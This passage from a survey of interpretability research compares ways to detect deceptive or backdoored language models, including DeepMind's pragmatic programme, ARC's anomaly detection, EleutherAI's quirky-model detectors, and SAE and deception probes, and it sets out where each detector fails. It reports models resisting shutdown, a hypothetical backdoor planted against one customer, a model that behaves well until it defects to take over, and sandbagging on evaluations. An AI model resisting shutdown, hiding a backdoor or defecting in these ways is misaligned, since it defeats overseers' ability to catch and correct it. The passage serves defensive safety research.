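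Nanda mostly argues about how useful each goal is, whereas the foundations argument is about what each goal requires. He considers a probe that catches some deception useful even if nobody ever certifies a model. He isn't very confident in his pessimism about human research, and he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a research programme along these lines. The team said it was disappointed by the progress from attempts, including its own, to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and chooses a "proxy task" that it can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade the team that it had moved closer to the North Star.

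For the problem of catching a scheming model, the team gives two possible North Stars. One is to identify hidden goals in future systems, with a proxy task of finding a hidden goal planted in a model organism in an auditing game. The other is to detect deception, with a proxy task of catching models lying in natural situations, such as when a user asks a model whether it faked a test. Each project can proceed without the other and without a complete list of features. Each goal has its own measure of success, and a method can be worth using even if it doesn't contribute to a harder goal.

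The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, training a probe, and steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. In one study, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without using any white-box methods. Other researchers later found that some coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

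According to the team, incomplete understanding can be enough for useful work. Its main example is Anthropic's use of steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. Nanda thinks interpretability has been too attached to narrow aims, such as fully reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception. He would also like researchers to investigate single incidents, for example to establish whether a model that put a security flaw into important monitoring code was scheming or confused. For the coding model, this would mean explaining one bad program for Tarn, a much smaller task than explaining all the programs the model could write.

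The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and at first measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a small number of features. Reconstruction improved, but nobody could say how useful an SAE with a given error would be. The team learned more when it tried SAEs on particular tasks, and it eventually gave them lower priority. It now thinks people should judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks too.

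Proxy tasks have their own risks. The team warns that a lie detector could score well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly reason about lying, yet miss strategic deception. The team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and regards it as one bet among several. The pragmatic programme is fairly small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that it has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

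### When bottom-up work pays off

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had earlier made a stricter argument, that mechanistic interpretability probably has to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. He uses the term for bottom-up work that matches neurons or circuits to parts of algorithms people understand, and then builds up an account of the whole model.

Greenblatt's standard is that researchers should nearly always be able to explain a randomly chosen part well enough to account for 90% of the "optimization" that training applied to it. Roughly, a model rebuilt from such explanations should perform as well as the original would have with 90% of its training computation. For a model with a trillion parameters, he expects the explanation to run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He contrasts this with research on curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond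 to curved lines. That research explained about half of the loss, a standard measure of a model's error, but probably well under 10% of the optimization. He adds that the researchers had heavily selected the parts they explained.

Greenblatt sees no way for bottom-up work to determine whether a model is deceptively aligned without explaining most of the model, at least if it is to compete with simpler methods. He expects more from top-down methods, whether black-box or white-box, because they can be useful without doing so. If he is right, a laboratory that wants a deception detector should not pursue enumeration in the hope of getting one along the way.

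The sceptical opening statement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), takes a similar view but allows that slow improvement can make a method useful even if it starts far from useful. One reader doubted that most researchers' hopes depend on explaining nearly all of a model's performance.

Many of Google DeepMind's examples of useful partial understanding come from probes, steering and reading a model's reasoning, methods Greenblatt does not object to. Its examples involving SAEs are better evidence against him. The team reports that researchers have used SAEs to tell whether a model recognises the person or thing a user asks about, and to help extract a hidden goal, even though SAEs leave much of a model unexplained.

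In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that researchers should optimise for each sub-objective separately, a practical conclusion close to the independence view. A team that wanted to catch deception would then compare all the ways of doing so, and choose interpretability only if it came out best. Charbel-Raphaël has since become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs and methods that read or alter concepts in a model's activations, but still defends the priorities in the post.

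### Objections to pursuing the goals separately

*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* raises the worry that the pragmatic programme has no larger plan. Ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, whereas pragmatic interpretability might only strengthen existing safety strategies.

A reader of Google DeepMind's announcement made the related objection that choosing projects by their expected impact within ten years may turn researchers away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had made a similar objection to Charbel-Raphaël's reasoning in 2023, arguing that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand.

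The reader first criticized a "marginalist" attitude in AI safety, then dropped the word as confusing and distinguished engineering from science instead. One sign of a scientific approach, in this sense, is that if it works, people will know in advance that it will. The reader thought ambitious interpretability aimed at this, while pragmatic interpretability aimed at engineering and might drift into gathering evidence to persuade politicians and lab leaders. A defender of the team replied that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could be what prevents a catastrophe, though developers might not know in advance that they would work.

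Their disagreement is partly about whether anyone needs certification. Developers can reasonably focus on detection if good odds are enough, but someone has to work on certification if they must know in advance that a model is safe. In that case, the independence view gives them a reason to fund certification directly, because it implies that no amount of progress on detectors will produce a certificate. Treating the goals as separate is not by itself a reason to drop the hardest ones.

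*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises how the programme measures success. It distinguishes understanding a model from improving a chosen metric, and argues that researchers who try to do both end up pursuing the metric. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but interpretability researchers have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it, so only research that beats the baselines survives. One example in the essay is a method that uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words. People can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the descriptions may include thoughts that the other model never had.

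The team's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers might predict how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour, then test the prediction. They can also explore freely and use a task only to check what they found. But judging each step of enumeration by its immediate results could still end the research too early. A new decomposition might halve the unexplained remainder without beating any simpler method on any current task, and Greenblatt suspects that decompositions become useful only when the remainder is very small. If so, stopping early would make enumeration's failure to help detection look like evidence that the goals are independent, even though nobody had carried the work far enough to find out.

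The foundations could also converge. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to Google DeepMind's post and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, holds that each side gets something important right and misses something. It credits the pragmatic side with grounding research in actual behaviour and data. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is optimistic that networks can be understood, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and so should be easier to understand than living things. But nobody designs the mechanisms that training produces, which makes this argument less reassuring.

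Heredity, Olah's example of a science that began without its molecular basis, shows how approaches that developed separately can later be combined. Livestock breeders long chose animals by pedigree and measured traits, without molecular biology. Many now also use DNA tests to choose young animals before their traits can be measured.

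## The view that anomaly detection could give strong assurance by itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives anomaly flagging a much larger role than it has in the two previous views, where it either ranks low in the order or has no place in it. In November 2022, ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, described its hope that a method for noticing when a model acts for unusual reasons could protect people even from a deceptively aligned model.

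Suppose the firm with the backdoored coding model had a detector that flagged every output the model produced for abnormal reasons, and the firm blocked whatever was flagged. Customers would then receive only programs that the model wrote for its normal reasons. If those reasons were safe, the firm would have something close to a certificate for the model and the detector together, much as it would with a proven filter. This assurance depends on the detector missing none of the outputs produced for abnormal reasons.

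### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner uses its predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. Some plans would keep the diamond in place, while others would end with someone tampering with the cameras so that it only appears to be there. The model predicts the same pictures in both cases.

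The procedure starts from trusted data, in which the diamond always appears safe and is safe. On this data the model predicts a specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond stays where it was. The first step is to find an explanation, which ARC calls π, of how the model's weights produce this pattern. For a model that simulates physics, π might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms, and that successive pictures match because the arrangement is stable.

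The second step is to check whether π still explains the model's prediction on a new input for which it again predicts a safe-looking diamond. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The pictures still match, but not because the atoms stayed where they were. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check, because the arrangement of atoms normally lasts by withstanding small disturbances, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happened to leave everything looking the same. Christiano suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera "for the normal reason".

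In ARC's notation, f here measures whether the diamond appears safe, and π explains how f varies over the trusted data D. For a new input x*, the method measures how much of its deviation from the average, f(x*) − E[f], π explains. If π leaves a large part unexplained, the input is an anomaly.

A real explanation will combine many reasons, and a few of them may be bad. Developers therefore choose a small number ε that they are confident exceeds the share of bad reasons in the trusted data. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the pattern could be the complete set of good ones. Of these sets, the method looks for the one that explains the new case least well, and flags the case if that set does not explain it.

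Suppose that for every million outcomes that look safe, π attributes 950,000 to nobody trying to steal the diamond, 49,999 to guards stopping a thief, and one to tampering. If ε is one in 100,000, a set of reasons must cover at least 999,990 of those outcomes. The set without tampering covers 999,999, which is enough, so the method flags a new case of tampering. Every set that covers enough outcomes includes guards stopping a thief, so the method doesn't flag a new case of that. The developers only have to keep bad reasons rare in the trusted data, without identifying which reasons are bad.

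### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC defines an explanation as a mathematical object that a computer program can use. ARC looks to heuristic arguments rather than proofs, because Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complex model's weights give rise to stable objects. These arguments often start from the presumption that two quantities are unrelated, then correct the estimate when there is a reason to.

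Mathematicians reason about prime numbers in this way. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for roughly one n in 200. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for n and n + 1, but one of those two is always even, so the corrected estimate is zero. Further facts can overturn a heuristic argument, but not a valid proof.

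Cumulant propagation is one such method for neural networks. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the activations, one layer at a time. These calculations may work well for a network with random weights. Training builds structure that the calculations miss, so the explanation has to supply it. The Alignment Research Center has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

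David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, reports in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that people would not be able to understand these explanations. An automated search would find them while the model was training, and another program would use them. Nobody would have to name a feature or decide whether one for Tarn Logistics looked suspicious. For the coding model, π would contain whatever normally leads from a request to its input checks, in whatever form the search found. When Tarn sent a request, π would not account for the missing check.

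The method still needs something close to a complete enumeration, though not one that people can read. If π left out an ordinary cause of the model's behaviour, ordinary outputs would look abnormal. Christiano now says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding of a model. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single explanation with roughly as many.

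### Catching a deceptive model as it defects

Christiano imagines a model that is trained to predict videos but actually aims to maximize the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it has worked out that it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model are active both times. In training, however, its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. When it defects, its answers vary with its strategy. ARC hopes that a detector could distinguish these two sources of variation.

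In 2023 Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a harder case to Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC. Suppose that every day a model has the same plan, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Filan doubted that its behaviour on day 50 would count as a new mechanism, since the model would still be following that plan. Xu answered that if training covers only the first 40 days, any explanation of the good behaviour has to include the fact that the model's check for day 50 always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the detector flags the run without any information about what the model will do next.

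This has two advantages over watching for harm directly. The detector might catch the plan before the model carries it out, and it might work even if the model had tampered with every sensor that could reveal the harm.

The method needs clean data, which Xu assumes. A model that knew about the method could let its deceptive reasoning influence small, harmless details of its output during training. That reasoning would then help cause normal variation, and π might include it.

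### Two methods with one name

Xu begins with a factory that wants to discard bad widgets. The factory measures every widget and rejects any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Nobody has to know what makes a widget bad. The same approach works on activations. The firm records them for trusted programs, calculates their average and spread, and flags new runs that fall far outside the usual range. EleutherAI, a research group, has tested detectors that score activations this way.

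Such scores take little compute to calculate, though they are not always reliable. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) argues that anomaly detection faces a "no free lunch" limit unless developers have strong prior knowledge of the task, as they do in many industrial settings. Factory engineers know which measurements of a widget matter, but nobody knows which measurements of a language model's activations separate a backdoor from a harmless but unusual request. Tarn's name may shift the activations no more than any other customer's name does, which would leave the score in its normal range.

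ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, even when a model is trying to deceive its developers. This requires a formal definition of an explanation, an algorithm that finds explanations, and a way to measure how much of a single output an explanation covers. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition and was dividing its research about equally among the three problems.

Anyone who ranks anomaly flagging as the easiest of the four goals must therefore mean the statistical score. ARC's method is at least as ambitious as enumeration. Work on statistical scores might still help with ARC's method. Christiano was enthusiastic about experiments because they could clarify the theory or produce something that worked on real networks even if it failed in the worst case. This supports only a weak research dependency, since ARC has worked on the theory without waiting for good statistical detectors.

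### Recognising an attack and finding a backdoor at rest

Christiano considers an experiment with backdoors the cleanest. Researchers train a model to do a task normally on a dataset D but to give very large outputs on a second dataset D*. Given an input that produces a large output, the detector has to decide whether the backdoor caused it. To make the test hard, the defender commits to a detection algorithm before an attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. Christiano thought that if the defender could reliably win, that would be real evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

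He contrasts this with the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in which participants receive a model and must decide whether it has a backdoor, or construct an input that triggers it. They never see an attack and might not know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. If the trigger could be any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, they would have 125 trillion candidates. Someone who checks requests as they arrive has one input to examine, and the mechanism behind an attack is active during the attack. ARC therefore expects this task to be much easier.

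"Easier" here compares two hard problems, and cryptography gives a reason to think both could be impossible if the defender has only the finished model. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) speaking only for himself, discusses the consequences in the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, the usual ways to analyse its mechanisms would be hopeless in the worst case. Its activations wouldn't help either, since anyone with the weights can already calculate them.

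ARC now proposes to watch training and record each structure as it forms. In 2022, Christiano expected the weights alone to be enough, because they determine everything the model does. ARC's newer position is closer to Hubinger's view of deceptive models.

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conceded that there was a good chance nobody would be able to find explanations of the behaviours that matter. Christiano was still optimistic. Researchers had plausible methods, such as learning features and working backwards from them through the model. He thought every other approach would probably fail too in the known examples where these methods broke down. And if finding explanations were the only obstacle left, ARC would have turned a confusing problem into a purely algorithmic one. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds that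 with a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding it becomes a search with an easily calculated objective. The search may still not finish in a reasonable time.

Features are a possible aid in this plan, so work on enumeration could speed up the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) kind of anomaly detection. ARC also expected that likely forms of mechanistic interpretability would be enough for its purposes, and that anything blocking its own plans would probably block interpretability too. Even with an explanation, a detector has to determine efficiently which mechanism produced a given output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* addresses this separate problem.

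Matolcsi came to doubt the plan while working on it. His greatest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data, so an explanation of the model has to treat this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, the model's good behavior whenever someone asks for it might also be treated as one, and the explanation would miss a deceptive model's reasons for behaving well. If brute facts aren't allowed, the search for explanations could waste effort on connections the model never made, such as deriving a theory of gravity from the separate facts that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth.

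ARC replied in 2026 that it now accepts brute facts only about the data, not about the model's own computation, and that it prefers simple ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The reply makes the plan clearer but more demanding, since the explanation now has to cover all the structure the model has learned. ARC has not yet tested this way of separating facts about the data from facts about the computation, and has given it less attention than the rest of the plan.

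### Late warnings

A detector that flags attacks only as they happen gives no advance warning. Once Tarn sent a request and the detector flagged it, the firm could block the program, take the model offline and retrain it on that request.

ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough when the stakes are high. Even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe if people depended on the model, for example to run a city's power supply. People might also be unable to judge what the right output would have been, even after the case was flagged. In 2022, Christiano said only that such situations would need some other mechanism. So even a perfect detector would give strong assurance only where someone could stop the model in time and knew what to do next.

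### False alarms

Suppose the trusted data contains no attempts to rob the vault. Later a thief arrives, and the model proposes a clever defence that works. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the data, so the detector may flag it as readily as tampering. In the numerical example, if guards had stopped a thief in only five of every million cases, a set of reasons could fail to cover those cases and still qualify, and the method would then flag every successful defence.

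ARC gives three answers. First, a model limited to familiar ways of protecting the diamond could still do so more skilfully than any person. Second, when the worry is deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar for people to review. Christiano puts most weight on the third answer, which uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence succeeds, both readings are normal because of a single earlier fact, that the diamond is safe, whereas readings faked by a thief have no such fact in common. A detector that looked for where the two causal histories meet could therefore accept the defence and reject the theft. Christiano had mostly set this idea aside until ARC knew more about what explanations would look like.

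One reader of ARC's proposal objected that, in important cases, we typically want a model to act for unusual reasons. Even an ordinary event could trigger an alarm. In Xu's own example, a model that has only run before 2024 might set one off on New Year's Day.

Xu separates new situations from the simpler case in which future requests come from the same distribution as the trusted data. He argues that the firm can flag everything new in the simpler case. If a mechanism didn't appear in a million trusted runs, it probably occurs in at most about one run in a million, so false alarms should be about as rare.

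That estimate holds for one mechanism at a time, and a large model may have many rare ones. Suppose the coding model has 10,000 harmless mechanisms that each operate once in a million requests. After a million trusted runs, about 3,700 of them will not have appeared, and together they will trigger a false alarm on about one request in 270. Over two million requests, the firm would get about 7,400 false alarms and one real alarm, from Tarn. Xu proposes collecting more data, and ten million trusted runs would remove nearly all of the false alarms. But those runs would also include about five requests from Tarn, so the flaw would count as normal unless someone noticed it.

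Xu hopes that real models have fewer mechanisms than this, because they handle new cases with general methods. A model that adds two numbers larger than any it has seen can use the same procedure it used for smaller ones, so the detector should not flag it. Filan pointed out that the result then depends on how broadly one describes a procedure. If the description is broad enough for learning a new board game to count as familiar reasoning, waiting for a chance to take over and then taking it might count as familiar too. ARC has no agreed rule for how broad the description should be. A commenter from ARC, giving a personal opinion, listed false alarms among the objections to the research plan that worried them most.

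### From flagging to estimation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved away from anomaly detection as its main target. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's turn in 2025 to a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. An estimate calculated from the weights would not require testing such an input. Estimating probabilities this low is a form of certification, and ARC hopes to train models until the estimated risk is acceptably small.

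By June 2026, Winer listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of this plan. He thinks it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked. But he reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for one. He says he can't even begin to explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic. The work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

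Research on that question has made early progress. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (ARC, 2026) shows that its method beats random sampling for a simple type of network before any training. An untrained network has no learned structure to explain, and a deceptive plan would be part of that structure.

Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding these explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

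Flagging still has a place in this plan, but it now depends on the estimator. In the discussion of his return, Christiano suggests using an estimator to calculate the probability that an investigation of the current run would find something horribly wrong. That probability should spike when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator would output nothing about an attempt. ARC would therefore build a certification tool first and then use it to flag individual runs, which reverses the usual order. The probability could stay low if the model could also deceive the investigators. To deal with that, Christiano still expects to need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, which is the problem he was trying to solve with the diamond.

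## Whether deeper understanding makes better detectors

ARC's plan assumes that a detector improves as it captures more of the reasons behind a model's output. Nobody has built ARC's detector, but researchers have tested cruder tools based on the same idea. If the four goals share a base, then of two detectors that both read a model's activations, the one that captures more of the mechanism should catch more problems. The independence view gives no reason to expect this, because a detector needs only a signal that accompanies the problem.

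### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors on "quirky" language models, a kind of model organism. The team trained each model on questions that name a character. The model learns to answer as accurately as it can when the character is Alice, and to follow a rule that is only sometimes right when the character is Bob. The questions cover simple topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. A detector has to use the model's internals to identify when the model is answering in Bob's way.

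In the first version, a simple method reached an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a detector could get a perfect score by noticing which name was in the prompt. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe a harder version with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The detectors learn what is normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names. They then judge the hardest quarter, with twelve new names of each kind. A good detector has to accept new names and harder questions as normal while still flagging Bob's rule.

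The simplest detectors score how far a new run's activations lie from the trusted average. Attribution-based detectors are meant to capture some of the mechanism behind the model's answer. For each attention head, they estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the head's activation were replaced with its average. This can distinguish two runs that have similar activations but whose answers came from different heads. A variant called probe shift also estimates how these replacements would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

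All three kinds read the model's internals. The simple scores lack only an account of which parts caused the answer. EleutherAI's best averages for Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, were as follows:

| What the detector has seen | Activations | Attribution | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data only | 0.871 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Trusted data and the unlabelled test set | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.864 |

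With trusted data only, attribution, probe shift and activation scores are nearly tied, and their order isn't stable. Johnston and colleagues later gave averages of 0.850 for attribution and 0.852 for probe shift, against 0.846 for the best activation score. Activations are clearly ahead only when the detector can examine the whole test set at once and look for a group of runs that differs from the trusted runs. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the team's mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

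Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Every method did poorly on sentiment and on SciQ, a set of science questions. SciQ was an unfair test because the correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones, so even Alice's answers to the hard questions would have looked unusual.

Mechanistic methods did much better on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The best attribution score reached 0.939, while the activation score that was best on average reached 0.568. So information about causes can reveal an anomaly that a simple distance misses. Averaging an activation score with an attribution score gave 0.909 on this dataset, but on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, it gave 0.851, while activations alone gave 0.988. A firm with no labelled anomalies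 couldn't tell whether adding the attribution score would improve detection or make it worse.

### When the quirk barely shows

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model, out of the early experiments to serve as a check. On Llama, the detectors still did well on arithmetic but poorly on everything else. Their average score on the population questions fell from 0.909 for Mistral to 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. Llama had generally learned Bob's rule less strongly, and on some datasets not at all, but it had learned the rule on the population questions. The team concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

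What best predicted a detector's success was how far apart Alice's and Bob's runs lay in the activations. EleutherAI measured this as

S = (distance between the two averages)² / (total variance of the activations).

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The Tarn Logistics backdoor might well have a low S, since a single customer's name and one missing check might not change the activations much.

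Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases. The scores of two such methods had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. Replacing raw activations with SAE features made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.99), even though one of the SAE scores only counted features that had never been active on trusted data. Attribution scores were less closely related to activation scores, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation scores did not.

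These results count against the strong form of research dependency for anomaly flagging, since simple scores did about as well without any account of causes. They are weaker evidence against a shared base, because the attribution methods captured little of the mechanism. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI estimated the effect of replacing activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt, one connection at a time. On several datasets, a connection between two late MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, contributed heavily to the switch. The attribution detectors could not have found this connection because they measured only attention heads.

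To find this connection, the team needed matched examples of normal and anomalous behaviour. It had to know about the quirk before it could locate the mechanism, so the method could not have flagged the quirk. In this case, knowing what to detect helped the team study the mechanism, but a detector based on mechanism would need the reverse.

A more recent paper, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), is more favourable to SAEs. It also trains anomaly detectors without unsafe examples. Moving one such detector from raw activations to SAE features raised its mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. The paper suggests that different groups of features are active for different kinds of input, so a detector can compare a new input with similar ones using only a few features. EleutherAI's SAEs may have lacked features of the quirk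 because they were trained on the original Llama rather than on its quirky versions. But the new gain is on a different task and for one detector that started with a fairly weak score, so it shows that a dictionary of features can help with flagging, not that it usually does.

### Probes on features and probes on raw activations

For targeted detection, the closest comparison is between a plain linear probe and one that uses SAE features. Researchers had good reason to expect the features to help, because a probe on raw activations can learn any accidental pattern that separates its training examples. If each feature stands for a real concept, a probe limited to a few features should have fewer such patterns to fit and work better in new situations.

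In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on requests with harmful intent. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations, using harmful and harmless requests, some combined with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They then tested the probes on other collections of requests, with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. These tests also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters instead of carrying it out.

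The plain probe scored 0.999 on the new material. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new material. Further training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Some of the loss came from the SAE itself, because the activations it rebuilt from its features were missing some information about harmful intent. The team also trained plain probes on these rebuilt activations. On familiar kinds of requests, these probes did almost as well as probes on the original activations, but on new kinds their AUROC was about 0.04 to 0.05 lower.

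Smith and colleagues couldn't determine why SAE probes fell short, and their two main explanations have opposite implications for whether the goals build on one another. One is that current SAEs miss or distort the relevant concepts, in which case better enumeration should eventually make better detectors. The other is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model. In that case, even a perfect list of features wouldn't give a short rule for detecting it, although a plain probe could still find a useful direction.

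Measuring how often features help requires more than one task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they chose the SAE features whose activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods that use raw activations.

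In their main test, Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helps someone who must choose a method before seeing the test results. The simulated person tries every method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and is scored on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the person chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce or when one class was rare. When they corrupted some of the training labels, SAE probes again did no better than plain probes.

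They also often did worse when the test material differed from the training material. One feature detected mentions of living rooms with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and a person reading its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no warning of this.

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage, but it depended largely on a weak baseline. SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in a text beat plain probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. When the plain probes could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

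Their comparison of eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 is the most direct evidence on whether work on enumeration helps detection. If it does, probes should improve as SAEs improve. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* shares Google DeepMind's doubts about judging SAEs by reconstruction, so the newer designs may not have become better at finding concepts.

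*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes how SAEs are trained so that they rely less on shortcuts. This substantially improves SAE probes on unfamiliar data, but probes on raw activations still do better. The improvement is some evidence for the weak form of dependency, since the same change also made the SAE's features more distinct.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) challenges plain probes as well. Suppose a probe's training data contains concept A with concept B, and B with C, but never A with C. If the model packs more concepts into its activations than they have dimensions, a linear probe can fail on the new combination. SAEs fail too. The paper proposes sparse coding, which works out the best combination of features separately for each input, whereas an SAE estimates it in one step with a trained encoder. In an artificial example with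 known concepts, sparse coding recovered them and an SAE did not. Nobody knows the true concepts in real language models, so researchers can't check the method this way there.

New combinations are a realistic problem for the firm with the coding model. It may have trained its probe on deliberate flaws in programs for other customers and on sound programs for Tarn, but never on a flaw in a program for Tarn. If a better decomposition reliably handled such cases and plain probes did not, that would be strong evidence that enumeration and detection share a base.

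### Probes for deception

Detecting harmful intent in a user's request is different from detecting deception by the model. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows Apollo's approach and describes how it works. The training data consists of 306 pairs of examples, each pair built around a true fact. One example in each pair begins with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learns to use the model's activations to distinguish the two. It then scores each token of a new response and averages those scores to rate the whole response.

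Apollo tested its probes in situations unlike simple statements of fact. In one, a model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Apollo compared several kinds of probe, including some based on SAE features, and that logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, best distinguished deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception. This agrees with Google DeepMind's result for harmful intent. The ranking doesn't show what share of deceptive responses the best probe catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

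Later tests suggest that such probes often respond to something narrower than deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data at every size. It then tested how fragile the probes were when the models answered in eight other styles, such as a pirate's or Shakespeare's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes, including Apollo's, on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and reports failures on role-play and reliance on accidental correlations.

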